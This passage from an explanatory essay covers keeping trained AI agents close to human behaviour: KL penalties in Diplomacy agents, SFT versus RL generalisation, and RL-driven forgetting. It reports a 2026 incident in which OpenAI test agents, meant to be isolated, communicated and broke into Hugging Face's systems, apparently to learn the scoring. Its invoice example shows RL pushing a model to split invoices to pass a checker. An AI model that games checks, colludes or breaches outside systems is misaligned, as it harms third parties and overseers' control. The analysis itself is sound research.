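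In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle learn by playing itself, without seeing any human games, a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. This guarantee doesn't hold when a player needs partners. Suppose two neighbours can attack a third from the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if the support order names exactly the move the other player makes. Suppose also that 90% of people go north. A program that has learned the convention of going south with copies of itself will succeed every time with them but only 10% of the time with people, even though south is no worse a plan than north.

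*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with DORA, an agent that learned entirely from playing itself. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human data, scored only 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't cooperate. One copy of either among six copies of the other scored 3.2% or 7.5%. This is strong evidence that the low scores came from mismatched conventions and not from a lack of skill.

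An agent that starts from human data drifts away from human play during further training if nothing holds it to that starting point. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an imitator on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. Later researchers noted that the self-play version did better among other self-trained agents but worse among imitators of humans.

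Jacob and colleagues gave their agent a KL penalty for departing from an imitator of human players. On each turn, the agent considers up to 30 of the imitator's most likely orders, estimates the resulting scores, and looks for orders that do well against what the other players may do, after subtracting the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against six imitators. With a weight of 0.001, it scored slightly more than a search with no penalty and predicted human orders better than that search did.

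A mild penalty can therefore improve an agent's results as well as its resemblance to people, but the evidence for better results is less solid. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, the penalised agent averaged 32.9% and an unpenalised search averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The unpenalised search also chose only from the imitator's 30 suggestions, so human play still constrained it. DORA, which had no such constraint, predicted 29.1% of human orders.

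The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's divergence from the imitator is at most the largest possible reward divided by the penalty weight. With scores up to 1 and a weight of 0.1, the limit is 10 nats on a single turn. Within that limit, the agent could be certain to give an order that the imitator gives only once in 22,000 turns. The agent stayed close to human play mainly because unusual orders rarely gained it much.

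### A tournament against people

The next agent, Diplodocus, used the penalty during self-play as well as when choosing its orders. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was, and the organisers paid them by the hour to remove a motive for colluding.

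Two other agents, DORA and BRBot, took part. BRBot had learned to score as highly as possible against imitators of humans, with no penalty for deviating from human play itself. Each agent played 50 games.

| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked human (13 games) | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
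| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, and the ranks come from ratings that adjust for opponents' strength. DORA's deficit is unlikely to be due to chance, and it scored about what an average player would. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so tournament games too early, against the organisers' rules. In a larger test among agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, each give or take a point, which is stronger evidence of an advantage over BRBot.

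Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Diplodocus did well in the tournament with only a tiny penalty on its own departures from human play. After the first turn, the penalty's weight was 0.0001, so an order a thousand times rarer in human play needed to add only 0.07 percentage points to the expected score to be equally attractive. At a weight of 0.1, it would have needed to add 69 points. Diplodocus assumed that the other players' weights varied between those two values, so the human standard shaped its predictions of their play much more than it restrained its own choices. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as one reason for its success. The other is that training with the penalty taught it to evaluate positions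 on the assumption that sensible, human-like play would follow.

The invoice firm wants a human model to keep its software from making payments that would alarm the clerk. Diplodocus instead used one to predict its neighbours' moves, and a player can use such predictions to exploit its neighbours as well as to cooperate with them. The score in Diplomacy is also exactly what players are trying to maximise, so the tournament can't show whether a penalty protects anyone from a badly chosen reward.

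### Fine-tuning and reward under changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where the instructions can change. The researchers first gave some supervised fine-tuning to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that could read text and images. They then trained one copy with more fine-tuning on correct answers and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

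In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as the instructions stated. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model learned to answer with compass directions, and in the test it had to answer with "left" and "right". The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

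| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The fine-tuned model has a similar problem to the car that learned to brake when its brake light was on. Every training example used the same rule, so a model that ignored the instructions and always applied that rule would predict the answers as well as one that followed them. A predictor of the invoice clerk could fail in the same way if all her records date from when payments over £5,000 needed a signature. It might keep applying that limit after the firm lowers it to £1,000, even with the new policy in its input.

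Reinforcement learning also used only one rule, so the lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. The model trained this way also received feedback on its attempts from a checking program and could try again. In the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking raised performance under the new rule by about 6 percentage points, compared with only 0.5 for a single round. Some of the benefit therefore came from the feedback, not just from replacing imitation with a reward.

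Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed imitation first. Without any fine-tuning, the model rambled so much that the checker couldn't find an answer to reward, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore a model that too much fine-tuning had fixed on the old rule.

Better data might narrow the gap. Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning and RLHF should in theory reach the same solution, but only with unlimited computation and data that cover every case. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to improve generalisation, and cites earlier work in which small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers reasoned as well as or better than models trained by reinforcement learning. The results of Chu and colleagues are best read as a warning about imitating narrow data. They also concern correct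 answers to puzzles, a much simpler standard than a person's behaviour.

### Staying near the start without a penalty

The navigation results suggest another explanation. Before fine-tuning, the model already got 80.8% of the steps right under the new rule, so fine-tuning must have destroyed an ability it had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this kind of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some copies by fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and tested them all on unrelated tasks.

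Copies trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task and kept nearly all their other abilities. Fine-tuned copies could improve as much, but only by losing many of those abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to where the training examples come from. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model answers a question with a wrong method 60% of the time, correct method B 30% of the time and correct method C 10% of the time. Keeping only the correct attempts gives a policy of 75% B and 25% C. It diverges from the original model by ln(1/0.4), or 0.9 nats, the least of any policy that is always right. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses method C would also make the model always right, but with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues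 prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest fully successful policy that the model can represent.

To check that distance was what mattered, they taught a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network could answer with any digit of the right kind, so there were many correct ways to label the images, and they could calculate which was closest to the network's existing behaviour. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In this experiment, the KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. (They measured the divergence from the original model to the new one, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the opposite direction.)

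They also compared four training methods and found that reinforcement learning's advantage did not come from learning from wrong answers. The two methods that trained on the model's own attempts forgot less, whether or not they also used incorrect attempts.

Reinforcement learning seems to limit drift even without a KL penalty, but the closest successful policy can still be far from the predictor. In the earlier example of an invoice with a discrepancy, the clerk's predictor holds the invoice 90% of the time, clears it normally 9.99% of the time and splits it into ten smaller invoices 0.01% of the time. If a checker passes any invoice marked as cleared, whether or not it was split, the closest policy that always passes clears the invoice normally 99.9% of the time and splits it 0.1% of the time. Splitting is ten times as likely as before but still rare. If the discrepancy is so serious that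 the predictor never clears the invoice normally, but still splits it 0.01% of the time, splitting is the only way to pass. Holding the invoice would be honest but would fail the check, so the closest successful policy splits it every time, at a divergence of 9.2 nats.

Mistral AI's developers had also found that their reasoning model drifted far from its starting point, even with a penalty. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, because they compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning at the same level of success, and a model may drift far with either method if training runs long enough. They used small models and don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. They measured lost abilities, so their results don't show whether a model starts to exploit its reward or write reasoning that people can't follow.

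### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows that pretraining a model on human text does not ensure that it will behave like a human after further training. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the evaluation organisation METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* According to METR, many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and joined in the attack, apparently to understand how the test's scoring worked. A group of employees taking a security exam would be very unlikely to break into another company to learn how the exam was marked. Nothing published appears to link the attack to the presence or absence of a deviation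 penalty, so the incident is not evidence that a penalty would have prevented it.

### Comparisons that are still missing

An obvious experiment is to train the same reasoning model several times with different KL penalties, including none, and measure both how often it exploits its reward and how easily people can follow its written reasoning. No published study seems to have done this. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, but in ordinary RLHF, where it did not measurably improve true quality at a given divergence. Readability is worth measuring separately because a model close to a predictor of human text will presumably reason in words that people understand, and a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve this.

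Match rates, like log loss, also provide very little information about rare disasters. Measuring those would require a test that counts harmful deviations separately, on a task where they are possible. The experiment with Mixtral and the silent teacher came closer to such a test than the games did.

The largest gap is in simulation, because no experiment seems to have given the same task to a predictor, a penalised agent and a simulated person and compared what they did. Researchers have tested Centaur against other models of human choice, but not against an agent built to do a job well while staying close to human behaviour.

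The chess results hint at what such a comparison might find. Adding search to an imitator improved its predictions most for strong players, and Jacob and colleagues report signs that it helped more in slower games. We would expect both results if modelling some of a person's thinking helps to predict what she does when she thinks harder. But the program explores 50 lines of play in a way no person does, so it is at most a crude simulation of deliberation.

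Chess would also suit a proper test. Researchers could ask players to choose a move after one minute and again after an hour. They could train a predictor, a penalised search and a simulated player using only the one-minute choices, and see which came closest to the choices made after an hour. Real people can supply an hour's thought for comparison, unlike the centuries of reflection in Christiano's early proposal.
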